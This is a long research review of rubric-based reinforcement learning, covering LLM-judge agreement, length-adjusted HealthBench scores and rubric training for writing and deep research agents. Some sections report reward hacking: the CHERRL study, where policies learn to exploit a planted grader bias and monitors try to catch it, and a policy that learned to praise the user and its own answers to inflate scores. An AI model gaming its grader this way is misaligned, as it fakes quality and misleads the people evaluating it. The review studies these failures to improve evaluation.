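| Effects on users | – | – | no result for a rubric-trained policy |

Human annotators clearly preferred the trained policy's fiction, so independent evaluation doesn't always produce worse results. In medicine, though, the results become less favourable as the overlap shrinks. No study in the table ran the most useful experiment, which would have physicians compare a policy's medical answers before and after rubric training, with everything else unchanged.

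OpenAI comes closest to measuring effects on users. The share of ChatGPT's health responses that automated monitors flagged for at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. But these monitors check the text of a response, not whether anyone's health improved. OpenAI also turns physicians' feedback into rubrics, so its expert panel may have the same idea of a good answer as the people who shaped the model.

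### When judges agree for the wrong reasons

The usual remedy for overlap is to add judges from other companies. This helps less than the number of judges suggests, because their mistakes tend to coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

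$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. A panel of three with the same correlation is worth about 2.1. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, a difference looked statistically significant only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

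*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) examines what LLM judges agree about. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored responses from 32 models to 100 writing tasks at 11 sampling temperatures, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges' average scores for each model gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses had a correlation of only 0.72.

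Those 32 models ranged from raw pretrained models, some of which produce incoherent text, to strong reasoning models. Near-perfect agreement on their order is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell two checkpoints of the same policy apart. Agreement was also lower for better models, which Song and colleagues attribute to reliance on surface features such as confident tone and tidy formatting. Part of this drop might have a simpler explanation, since correlations tend to fall when the responses are all similar in quality.

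One example fits their explanation. The task was to write a pitch to investors for an education company in China, and the response projected rapid growth in for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. Claude gave it 9.3 and Gemini 9.9, praising its professional presentation. None of the three judges' evaluations accounted for China's 2021 ban on this business. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before drawing up a rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

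The procedure lowered agreement from 0.64 to 0.43 for one of the two models they tested this way, and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. They take the drop as evidence that the original consensus was shallow. However, each judge now had its own rubric, which would lower agreement by itself. When Gemini and GPT-5.1 both used a knowledge-based rubric that Claude had written, their agreement was 0.61 and 0.65, close to the original level. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the separate rubrics.

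A shared rubric can produce much of the agreement between judges by itself. In a related test, judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.24 when they wrote their own rubrics, and about 0.62 when they were given the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) with no further instructions. Agreement between a training grader and an outside evaluator is therefore weak evidence that a response is good if both use the same rubric. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they can't say which procedure was more accurate.

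A comparison with real outcomes is less ambiguous. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to different users and records which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict the winners. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the results, and 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

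### Planting a bias to see who notices

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has, which makes it hard to test whether an evaluation would expose them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known bias. Their testbed, CHERRL, trains a policy on

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

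where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric reward and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction following and on HealthBench, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge.

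The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between update 68 and update 478. It exploited a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good responses. Blessings in medical answers were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at update 68. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and exploitation took 460 updates to begin. A short run can therefore show no exploitation because it ended before the policy found the weakness.

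The finished policies show which evaluations would have caught the problem:

| Training task and planted feature | Test close to the training task | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, none | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, none | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

For instruction following, the test close to the training task was IFBench, whose constraints a program can check. The policy that praised itself scored almost 10 points lower there than the policy trained without the added bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, it scored 2 points higher. That gain could be chance, but Arena-Hard showed no sign of the loss on IFBench. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge has a similar bias. After medical training, Arena-Hard did detect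 the self-praise but not the blessings.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could detect the hacking from the training logs. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, but not the clean reward. Its best version compared early responses with late ones and placed the start of hacking within 20 updates of the reference point on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison covers only runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A deliberately added bonus is also probably easier to detect than the mix of biases in a real grader.

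### How OpenAI changed HealthBench scores

Length is one shared bias that evaluators can partly correct for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) introduced length-adjusted scores for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' tasks. OpenAI was concerned that developers could raise scores by making responses longer without making a model more useful or safer.

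With the score $s$ on a scale from 0 to 100 and an answer of $\ell$ characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-p\,\frac{\ell-2000}{500}$$

where $p$ is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters receive a bonus. OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The figures below are for the full HealthBench, and those for the newest model come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

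| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from fifth to first. It can also reverse the order of models from different companies. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and trails by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards.

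The effect could be much larger for rubric-trained policies. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised its HealthBench score by 5.5 points, while its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. OpenAI's formula would deduct about 52 points for that growth. OpenAI estimated the penalty from its own models, so it is unreliable this far outside their usual range of lengths, but even a tenth of it would cancel nearly the whole gain.

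With the length adjustment, an empty answer that earned no credit and broke no rules would get almost 16 points on HealthBench Hard, more than many small models earn without the adjustment, so papers need to report both adjusted and unadjusted scores. Developers can also aim for the length that the adjustment favors. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system of several cooperating agents, capped the system's answers with the penalty in mind. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score on HealthBench Professional rose from 61.7 to 62.7. If both scores include the penalty, the shorter answers earned about 3.6 points less from the rubric itself. OpenAI notes that its own models don't see details of the penalty in their prompts.

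Shorter answers also don't rule out reward hacking. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that rubric training cut the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, but it still warns that the policy could be using shortcuts. It recommends independent criteria written by people, adversarial test cases, and checks for repetitive or templated answers.

### What physicians' criteria add

Using the same grader in training and testing doesn't make the evaluation entirely circular when a physician wrote the rubric, because the rubric may contain information that the grader lacks. In the bicarbonate example, the judgment about the dose came from the rubric, and the grader only had to read the answer correctly.

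Language models judge individual criteria about as well as people do, at least on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel members' agreement with human experts was within the range reported between human experts. Judging each criterion in a separate call changed agreement by less than 1.5 points. But agreement depends on the kind of criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement between people on a factual rubric, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective ones.

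In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, a panel also adds little over a single model. The unanimous verdict of three models matched the experts with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.9 and 81.3. Either the models share most of their errors, or the experts' own inconsistency limits how high any grader can score.

More importantly, the experts had marked responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies that had learned what graders overrate. Human-level agreement on ordinary answers is a good reason to use a model as the evaluator, but it doesn't establish that the model can accurately score answers from a policy trained against a grader.

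### A minimum standard and its cost

A paper that claims a gain from rubric training should at least do the following:

1. Name the training grader, the rubric writer, the evaluator and the source of the test prompts, including model versions.
2. Score the starting model, the trained policy and a policy trained without rubrics with an evaluator from a company that supplied neither the grader nor the rubric writer, on criteria from a separate source.
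3. Report answer length, and both adjusted and unadjusted scores where an adjustment exists.
4. Include a related test that a program can mark.
5. Have people who know the field compare about 200 pairs of answers from before and after training, without a rubric and without knowing which is which.
6. Have them also mark about 500 criteria on the trained policy's own answers, to check the evaluator where it is most likely to fail.
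7. Publish a sample of responses from early and late in training.

The independent evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is cheap at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If grading an answer takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, scoring 1,000 answers costs about $32, and scoring 1,000 from each of the three models costs about $95.

Human judgment costs more. At five minutes per pair and one minute per criterion, the two expert tasks take about 25 hours, or $3,750 at $150 an hour. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half. At $2.50 per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $1,400, and their 32-billion-parameter run would cost about $7,700. The expert work would more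 than double the budget of a small academic experiment, which probably explains why so few papers include it. For a company like OpenAI, whose physicians have already reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, the expense would be trivial.

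## Creative and subjective writing

Spending more on expert judges would help less with writing than with medicine. Evidence from patients can show which of two physicians is right about a dose, but two readers who disagree about a story may both be right, because they want different things from it. Researchers therefore have to decide whose taste a reward for writing should represent.

Originality is also hard to put in a rubric. A criterion can require an original story, but specifying the original element makes it predictable. If a rubric rewards twist endings, the policy will learn to write them, and readers will come to expect them. The grader won't detect the repetition, because it is given only the stories written for one prompt.

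A story can also meet every criterion and still be dull. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) includes two stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, which asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In one, a woman sings to applause, bows and then reaches for the shampoo. In the other, Satan defeats God, and the last words place the fight in an asylum. Both stories meet the length limit and have a twist, so a checklist of those requirements would score them equally. Readers gave more votes to the story about the singer, even though it wavers between past and present tense and would lose credit on a grammar criterion.

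Fein and colleagues read 50 such pairs closely and found that the less popular stories more often felt dry, while the popular ones tended to have an unexpected turn or a good joke. Grammatical errors and incoherence did not generally set the less popular stories apart.

### How often readers and judges agree

Readers do agree more often than chance would predict. When three annotators compared stories from trained and untrained policies for *Rubric Curriculum RL*, they were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs. If ties were not allowed, that implies average pairwise agreement of about 80%, compared with 50% by chance. Fein and colleagues also cite psychology research that found high agreement among expert readers of prose and poetry. But agreement depends on which stories are compared, and it is easier to agree about a trained and an untrained policy than about two competent stories.

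LitBench measures how well language models predict readers' choices. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, and the story with more Reddit votes in each pair counts as the better one. Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the newer story had clearly more votes, so it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs by length, because readers' favourites had been longer 65% of the time.

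| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| Judge trained on LitBench, with written reasoning | 72% |
| Judges trained on LitBench, without written reasoning | 78% |

The untrained judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. Votes also reflect humour, timing and an author's reputation, so even a perfect judge of quality wouldn't reach 100% accuracy. Written reasoning lowered accuracy by about 6 points here, although it usually helps a judge in mathematics.

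A judge trained to predict votes on one forum may not have learned much about writing in general. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best trained judge to pick the best and worst. Crowd-workers preferred the story picked as best only 56.4% of the time. Either the stories differed little in ways that readers cared about, or the judge's skill did not carry over to machine-written fiction. The judge's results on five sets of preferences from other sources, largely about machine-written text, give some support to the second explanation. It was right 47% to 54% of the time on four sets and 67% on the fifth.

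### Three attempts from 2025

The first attempts to train writing policies this way mostly relied on judges of about this quality. In *Writing-Zero* (June 2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba tried to avoid fixed criteria. Their 32-billion-parameter judge reads two responses, writes principles suited to that pair, criticizes both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. They trained the judge with a verifiable reward, since a program can check whether the higher score went to the response that people had preferred. To train the policy, they picked one response from each group at random as a reference. The others earned +1 if they beat it and −1 if they didn't.

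The judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of creative pieces, while a conventional reward model, which had much more training data, reached 64.7%. When two drafts are 10 points apart, picking the better one 57.5% of the time gains an average of 0.75 points over choosing at random. But training repeats that small gain many times. On the team's own test set, the score of the policy trained with the judge rose from 1.23 to 3.84, compared with 2.83 for a policy trained with the conventional reward model. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise judge may not account for the whole difference.

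The conventional run's responses degenerated largely into gibberish, yet the policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, which a language model grades, compared with 8.55 for DeepSeek-R1. A gain on WritingBench alone is therefore weak evidence of better writing.

Human evaluators saw smaller differences than the automatic scores suggest. Jia and colleagues also took a policy that had first learned from example responses, trained it further, and asked people to compare the two versions on 166 tasks. The evaluators judged the further-trained version better on 47 tasks, worse on 13 and about equal on 106. Compared with a policy trained with the conventional reward model, they judged it better on 28 and worse on 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

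*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2025) used rubrics on a much larger scale. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, collected more than 10,000 rubrics from people and language models and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,000 prompts. In early runs, the model learned to praise the user's question and describe its own answers as excellent. The team then added a rule that scores any such answer zero, which allowed longer training.

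The average score across seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The largest gain, 13 points, was on a test of how well a model judges writing. The policy gained about 4 points on each of the two benchmarks that test writing itself.

The team also found a trade-off between skills, which it calls a seesaw. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by 6.0 and 5.9 points. Training only on instruction following lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. To reduce the trade-off, the team trained on instruction following first and creative tasks afterwards. This kept most of both gains, although the final model still lost 1.9 points on one of the instruction tests.

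One of the team's examples raises doubts about how well the grader judges style. The rubric for a "plain narrative" style asks for short, simple sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained policy invented a solo trek through the Alps and wrote, "My body was a symphony of ache". It described the wind as "like a whispered secret" and the mountain as a companion. Many readers would call this the kind of prose the rubric was meant to prevent, and a criterion against clichés only works if the grader recognizes them.

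The third attempt, *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025), comes closest to testing whether a policy can satisfy a checklist while writing worse. The team used a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons of writing quality and a separate model that checked explicit requirements such as length and format. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on each reward alone and on combinations of the two. WriteEval measures how often a response beats the one experts chose as the best from six other models. The last two columns show results on instruction-following tests.

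| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Rewarding only the requirements made the policy better at complex instructions and worse at writing. Rewarding only quality had the opposite effect, and responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens. Claude models judged the writing, so the scores carry the usual risks of using a model as a judge, but a general bias toward trained policies would not easily explain why writing scores fell under one reward and rose under the other.

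RLMR combines the rewards by subtracting a penalty from every response that breaks a requirement. The penalty is just large enough to put all such responses below the group's average. If $k$ of $n$ responses break a requirement, $r_i$ is the quality score of response $i$, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the offenders and $\gamma$ is the required distance below the average, the penalty must satisfy

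$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Suppose three slogans score 8, 7 and 4, and the highest-scoring one is too long. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty is $(27-19)/2=4$. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so training reinforces only the slogan that scored 7. This works well for word limits, which a response either meets or breaks. It doesn't help judge which of two acceptable slogans is wittier, so the method still depends on the reward model to make that judgment.

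Human evaluators also favoured RLMR, though less clearly than the 72.75% win rate in the paper's abstract suggests. In the detailed results, which allow ties, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on quality alone and 33.5% of those with the policy trained on the average.

### Judges that prefer the machine's version

Work in 2026 turned to the weaknesses of the judge and the rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* found that under a fixed rubric, a policy's reward for fiction rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against its starting model did not consistently improve. One response was to add criteria gradually. Researchers at Meta instead tried learning the criteria from good human writing.

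They announced the work in September 2026 in a post titled "Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI". "Slop" is a common name for fluent but poor machine-written text. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston claimed the team had solved the problem. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) published a full technical account in *Aligning Autoresearch* on October 30.

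In one study, researchers first tested language models as judges of academic writing. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written computer science papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, seeing the pair in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the models instead scored both versions with a rubric that a language model had generated for the section, the replacement scored higher every time.

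The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A replacement section that summarized the whole paper earned full credit, while the original lost credit for omitting details that its author had left for later. Similarly, policies trained with medical rubrics covered everything and buried the main advice.

This finding also weakens the evidence from the earlier comparison of domains, in which two language models almost always preferred the rubric-trained model's writing to the untrained model's. Judges that prefer thorough machine prose to an expert's selective prose could easily agree on that verdict because the writing was more thorough, even if it was no better.

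All this assumes that the originals are better than the replacements. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but Li and colleagues did not have independent readers compare the two.

### Learning criteria from expert writing

Li and colleagues call their method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It needs no new human ratings:

1. Collect good human writing, and split each piece into a context and the passage that the expert wrote next.
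2. Have the current policy write its own version of the passage from the same context.
3. Give a language model a set of instructions for writing rubrics, and have it write a rubric for each context without seeing either version.
4. Have a judge score both versions with the rubric, and compute how far the expert is ahead.
5. Show another model, the optimizer, the instructions, the result and the worst failures. It revises the instructions to increase the expert's lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
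6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times and keep the best instructions.
7. Train the policy with GRPO on the resulting rubrics, then return to step 2 with the improved policy. Stop when the optimizer can no longer find criteria that favour the expert.

Let $m$ be the instructions, and let $S_m(x,y)$ be the score of passage $y$ in context $x$ under the rubric that they produce. With $y_H$ for the expert's passage and $y_\theta$ for the policy's, steps 3 to 6 search for the $m$ that maximizes

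$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_m(x,y_H)-S_m(x,y_\theta)\big]$$

Step 7 then updates the policy to maximize $\mathbb{E}[S_m(x,y_\theta)]$. The expert's passage does not appear in that reward, so the policy can score higher than the expert by doing too much of what the rubric favours. New rubrics are supposed to catch this in the next round.

In a trial with 13 papers, the experts' average mark on papers held out from the search went from 4.2 points below the machine's to a peak of 2.76 points above it. Most of the change came from the machine's marks, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' marks rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The revised rubrics had less on content and rewarded economy, careful selection and staying within the section's purpose.

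Keeping sections within roughly 15% of the original length also matters. Without this limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long, which tended to raise their rubric scores.

### Results for papers, stories and encyclopedia articles

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B separately on three tasks, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader and GPT-5.6 as the evaluator. They scaled the scores so that the experts' writing gets 10. For paper sections, the score is the lowest of three, each from a different round of rubrics.

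| Task | Before | After | Best other model | Human readers, trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing section of a paper | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 16 to 2 |
| Continuation of a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 19 to 1 |
| Section of a Wikipedia article | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) | – |

The main weakness of the human results is that the authors made all 38 judgments themselves. For the paper sections, they rated passages meant for their own papers. They didn't know which model had written which version, but they knew what the rubrics rewarded and could probably often recognize a section that tried to summarize the whole paper. The small sample is a lesser concern, because even allowing for chance, the true preference is very likely above 65% for papers and 75% for stories. Both tests also compared the trained policy only with its own starting version,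 so they give no evidence that readers would prefer it to Claude, GPT-5.6 or the original authors.

The rubric scores have a different weakness, because the policy trained on two of the three sets of rubrics for papers. The scores on each set show how much this matters:

| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
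| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the policy outscored the experts on the rubrics it trained on, but its score fell 3.4 points on the second set and did not improve on the third. The optimizer wrote the second set to expose that policy's faults, so a low score was likely. However, the untrained model scored 10.4 on the same rubrics, which suggests that training caused some of those faults.

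The second round repaired the damage but did not improve on the untrained model's score. The best estimate of real progress is the gain from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, which the policy never trained on. The policy ties with Claude Opus 5.5 on that set, though the comparison is probably slightly unfair to it because the set targets the policy's remaining weaknesses.

A 27-billion-parameter model that matches a frontier model on any fair test of writing would still be impressive. Stories had only one round, so their gain from 2.8 to 8.2 was measured on the kind of rubric the policy trained on. The fall after the first round for papers is a good reason to discount the gain for stories.

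Li and colleagues attribute the poor Wikipedia result partly to the grader. When they tested several judges on the learned rubrics, the weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, rated machine-written stories and Wikipedia articles above expert-written ones, while stronger judges rated the expert writing higher. The task may matter as much as the grader, because the policy receives the surrounding text for a paper or a story but only a title and a heading for Wikipedia, often on an obscure subject. A rubric can't supply facts the model never learned, even if it rewards them. Larger models, which have generally learned more facts, did much better.

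### Changes in style and the risk of sameness

The story rubrics did not capture a large change in style that a short program could measure. After training, the policy's sentences were twice as long on average and far longer than the human authors' sentences. The policy also went from using too few semicolons to too many.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | Rubrics and code reward |
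|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric reward by a score for how closely such features matched the human passage. This brought most of the features much closer to the human figures without lowering the rubric score. A program can therefore compute some of the reward even in creative writing. The identical rubric scores also show that the judge's scoring was almost unaffected by the difference between 27 and 20 words per sentence, which most readers would notice within a page.

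These averages describe a typical story but don't show whether the stories became more alike. There is good reason to expect that they would, because GRPO makes high-scoring responses more likely and an ordinary rubric reward doesn't penalize a story for resembling others the policy has written. Blind comparisons of individual stories would also miss the problem, since a reader who sees only one of the similar stories might be happy with it.

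*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports an entropy ratio, which appears to measure how much of the starting model's variation in word choice remains after training. The ratio was 0.73 for a policy trained on a fixed rubric and 0.93 for one trained with gradually added criteria, while their scores on the same writing benchmark were almost equal, at 80.3 and 80.9. A policy can therefore keep more of its variety without scoring lower. But it can vary its words and still tell the same story, with the same kind of hero and the same consoling last paragraph. A better test would have readers count the different ideas in ten stories written for one prompt.

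Expert examples could narrow the range in another way. Meta's stories come from out-of-copyright books, and the team favoured Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners when choosing examples for the rubrics. A policy that learns from them is trained towards one respected but dated kind of fiction. Reddit voters, who liked wordplay and absurd twists, might well rank its stories below those of the untrained model.

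### Common faults and rare merits

The evidence from writing suggests that rubrics are better at removing common faults than at producing rare strengths. The Meta team preferred the trained policy's paper sections because they stayed in scope and left out needless detail. In fiction, the team criticized the untrained model for ignoring the author's style and for similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". These faults recur across hundreds of responses, so a criterion can describe them in advance. The qualities that made readers vote for the story with the singer in the shower are specific to it, so a criterion describing them would fit almost no other story.

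This would explain why the clearest gains are over fairly small starting models, which have many common faults to remove. It also implies that the gains should shrink as the starting model gets better, which researchers could test by training a frontier model the same way.

The source of the criteria matters as much as their number. A language model asked what a good introduction needs tends to list what it should contain. The Meta team got criteria about selection and economy only after comparing machine writing with expert writing, which contains information that the judge did not apply unprompted. The physician's dose in the bicarbonate rubric also supplies such information. The approach could extend to other fields with large archives of expert work, such as legal opinions, as long as the archive is better than what the model already writes. Under the learned rubrics, high-quality human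 papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's writing, but low-quality ones scored only 0.37 higher.

However, the method does not offer a clear route to the "superhuman text" in the title of Meta's post. Its rubrics reward whatever separates expert writing from the policy's, and the loop stops when the optimizer finds no such difference. It may stop because the policy writes as well as the experts, or because the optimizer is too weak to detect the remaining differences. Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1, one of the three optimizers that Li and colleagues tried, struggled to find criteria that favoured the experts even when the other two could.

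## Research reports and research plans

A research report is easier to grade than a story because a reader can check some of its claims against sources. One question in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* is whether artificial turf with recycled plastic microbeads causes permanent lung damage. The checkable parts of a good answer include particle sizes, exposure levels and measured declines in lung function. But the writer also has to choose which studies to discuss, reconcile conflicting findings, and decide whether the evidence shows permanent damage. Two toxicologists could read the same studies and disagree on all three judgments.

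Rubrics for reports usually mix factual and logical criteria, and the instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) label each kind. A factual criterion must come with evidence from a source, but a logical criterion, such as one about causal reasoning or the quality of the conclusion, needs none. The label shows where the reward depends on the grader's own judgment, but a simple average ignores it. If ten of eleven equally weighted criteria are factual and the other is about whether the conclusion is sound, a report with every fact right and the wrong conclusion scores 0.91.

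A program can only partly check a report's citations. It can confirm that a cited page exists, but telling whether the page supports the claim requires reading it. This question is much narrower than whether the report is good, so a language model has a better chance of answering it correctly.

### How DR Tulu's rubrics follow the search

A deep research agent is a language model that searches for sources over many steps and then writes a long, cited answer. Developers of open agents had mostly trained them with verifiable rewards on short questions with known answers, and the skill did not carry over well to reports. One such agent, Search-R1-7B, averaged 14.9 on four long-answer benchmarks, while an ordinary Qwen3-8B given search results averaged 36.5. The two started from different models, so the comparison is rough.

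In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent directly on long answers, with rubrics as the reward. They argue that a fixed rubric suits this task badly. Research questions are often underspecified, so a short rubric written in advance misses many ways of answering well. If a language model writes the rubric from memory, without search results, it can also overlook important evidence and subtle errors. And because the rubric never changes, the policy can learn to exploit it over the course of training.

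Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics, works as follows:

1. Before training, search the web for each question and have GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. At each update, have the policy answer the question several times, running its own searches.
3. Show GPT-4.1 all the answers, what each search found, and the current rubric. It writes positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria for bad habits.
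4. Have GPT-4.1-mini score every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. Drop the added criteria on which all the answers score the same, rank the others by how much the scores vary, and keep only the top few.

The rubric writer has the results of several searches, while the policy has only the results of its own. This gives the writer an advantage even if it is no better at research than the policy, which helps create a generation-verification gap.

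The score for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,J_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $J_k$ is the grader's score on criterion $k$. Negative criteria have negative weights and count only in the numerator. For example, policies can raise their citation scores by copying retrieved text word for word. If two positive criteria have weight 1 and a new criterion against copying has weight −1, an answer that meets both positive criteria by copying falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

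The ranking in step 5 reduces the amount of grading, but it probably also removes criteria that reward rare merits. In a group of eight answers, a criterion that four answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single answer meets has 0.33. When there are too many criteria, a criterion describing an insight that only one answer had is therefore dropped first. A criterion against copying also disappears once no answer copies, and copying could then return until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

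### What DR Tulu gained

Training began with supervised learning on 16,000 examples of research by GPT-5, followed by reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. SQAv2 tests summaries of scientific literature and gives citations considerable weight. DeepResearchBench covers general topics.

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
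| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| After 1,000 updates | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Final DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

(The paper gives the average after supervised training as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.)

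Supervised training contributed about two-thirds of the total gain and took 136 GPU-hours, compared with 27,000 for the final reinforcement learning run. More of the same supervised data would probably not have replaced that run, since scores on long answers had largely levelled off with half of the data. A stronger control would be supervised training on the answers that score best on the rubric, but Shao and colleagues did not report one.

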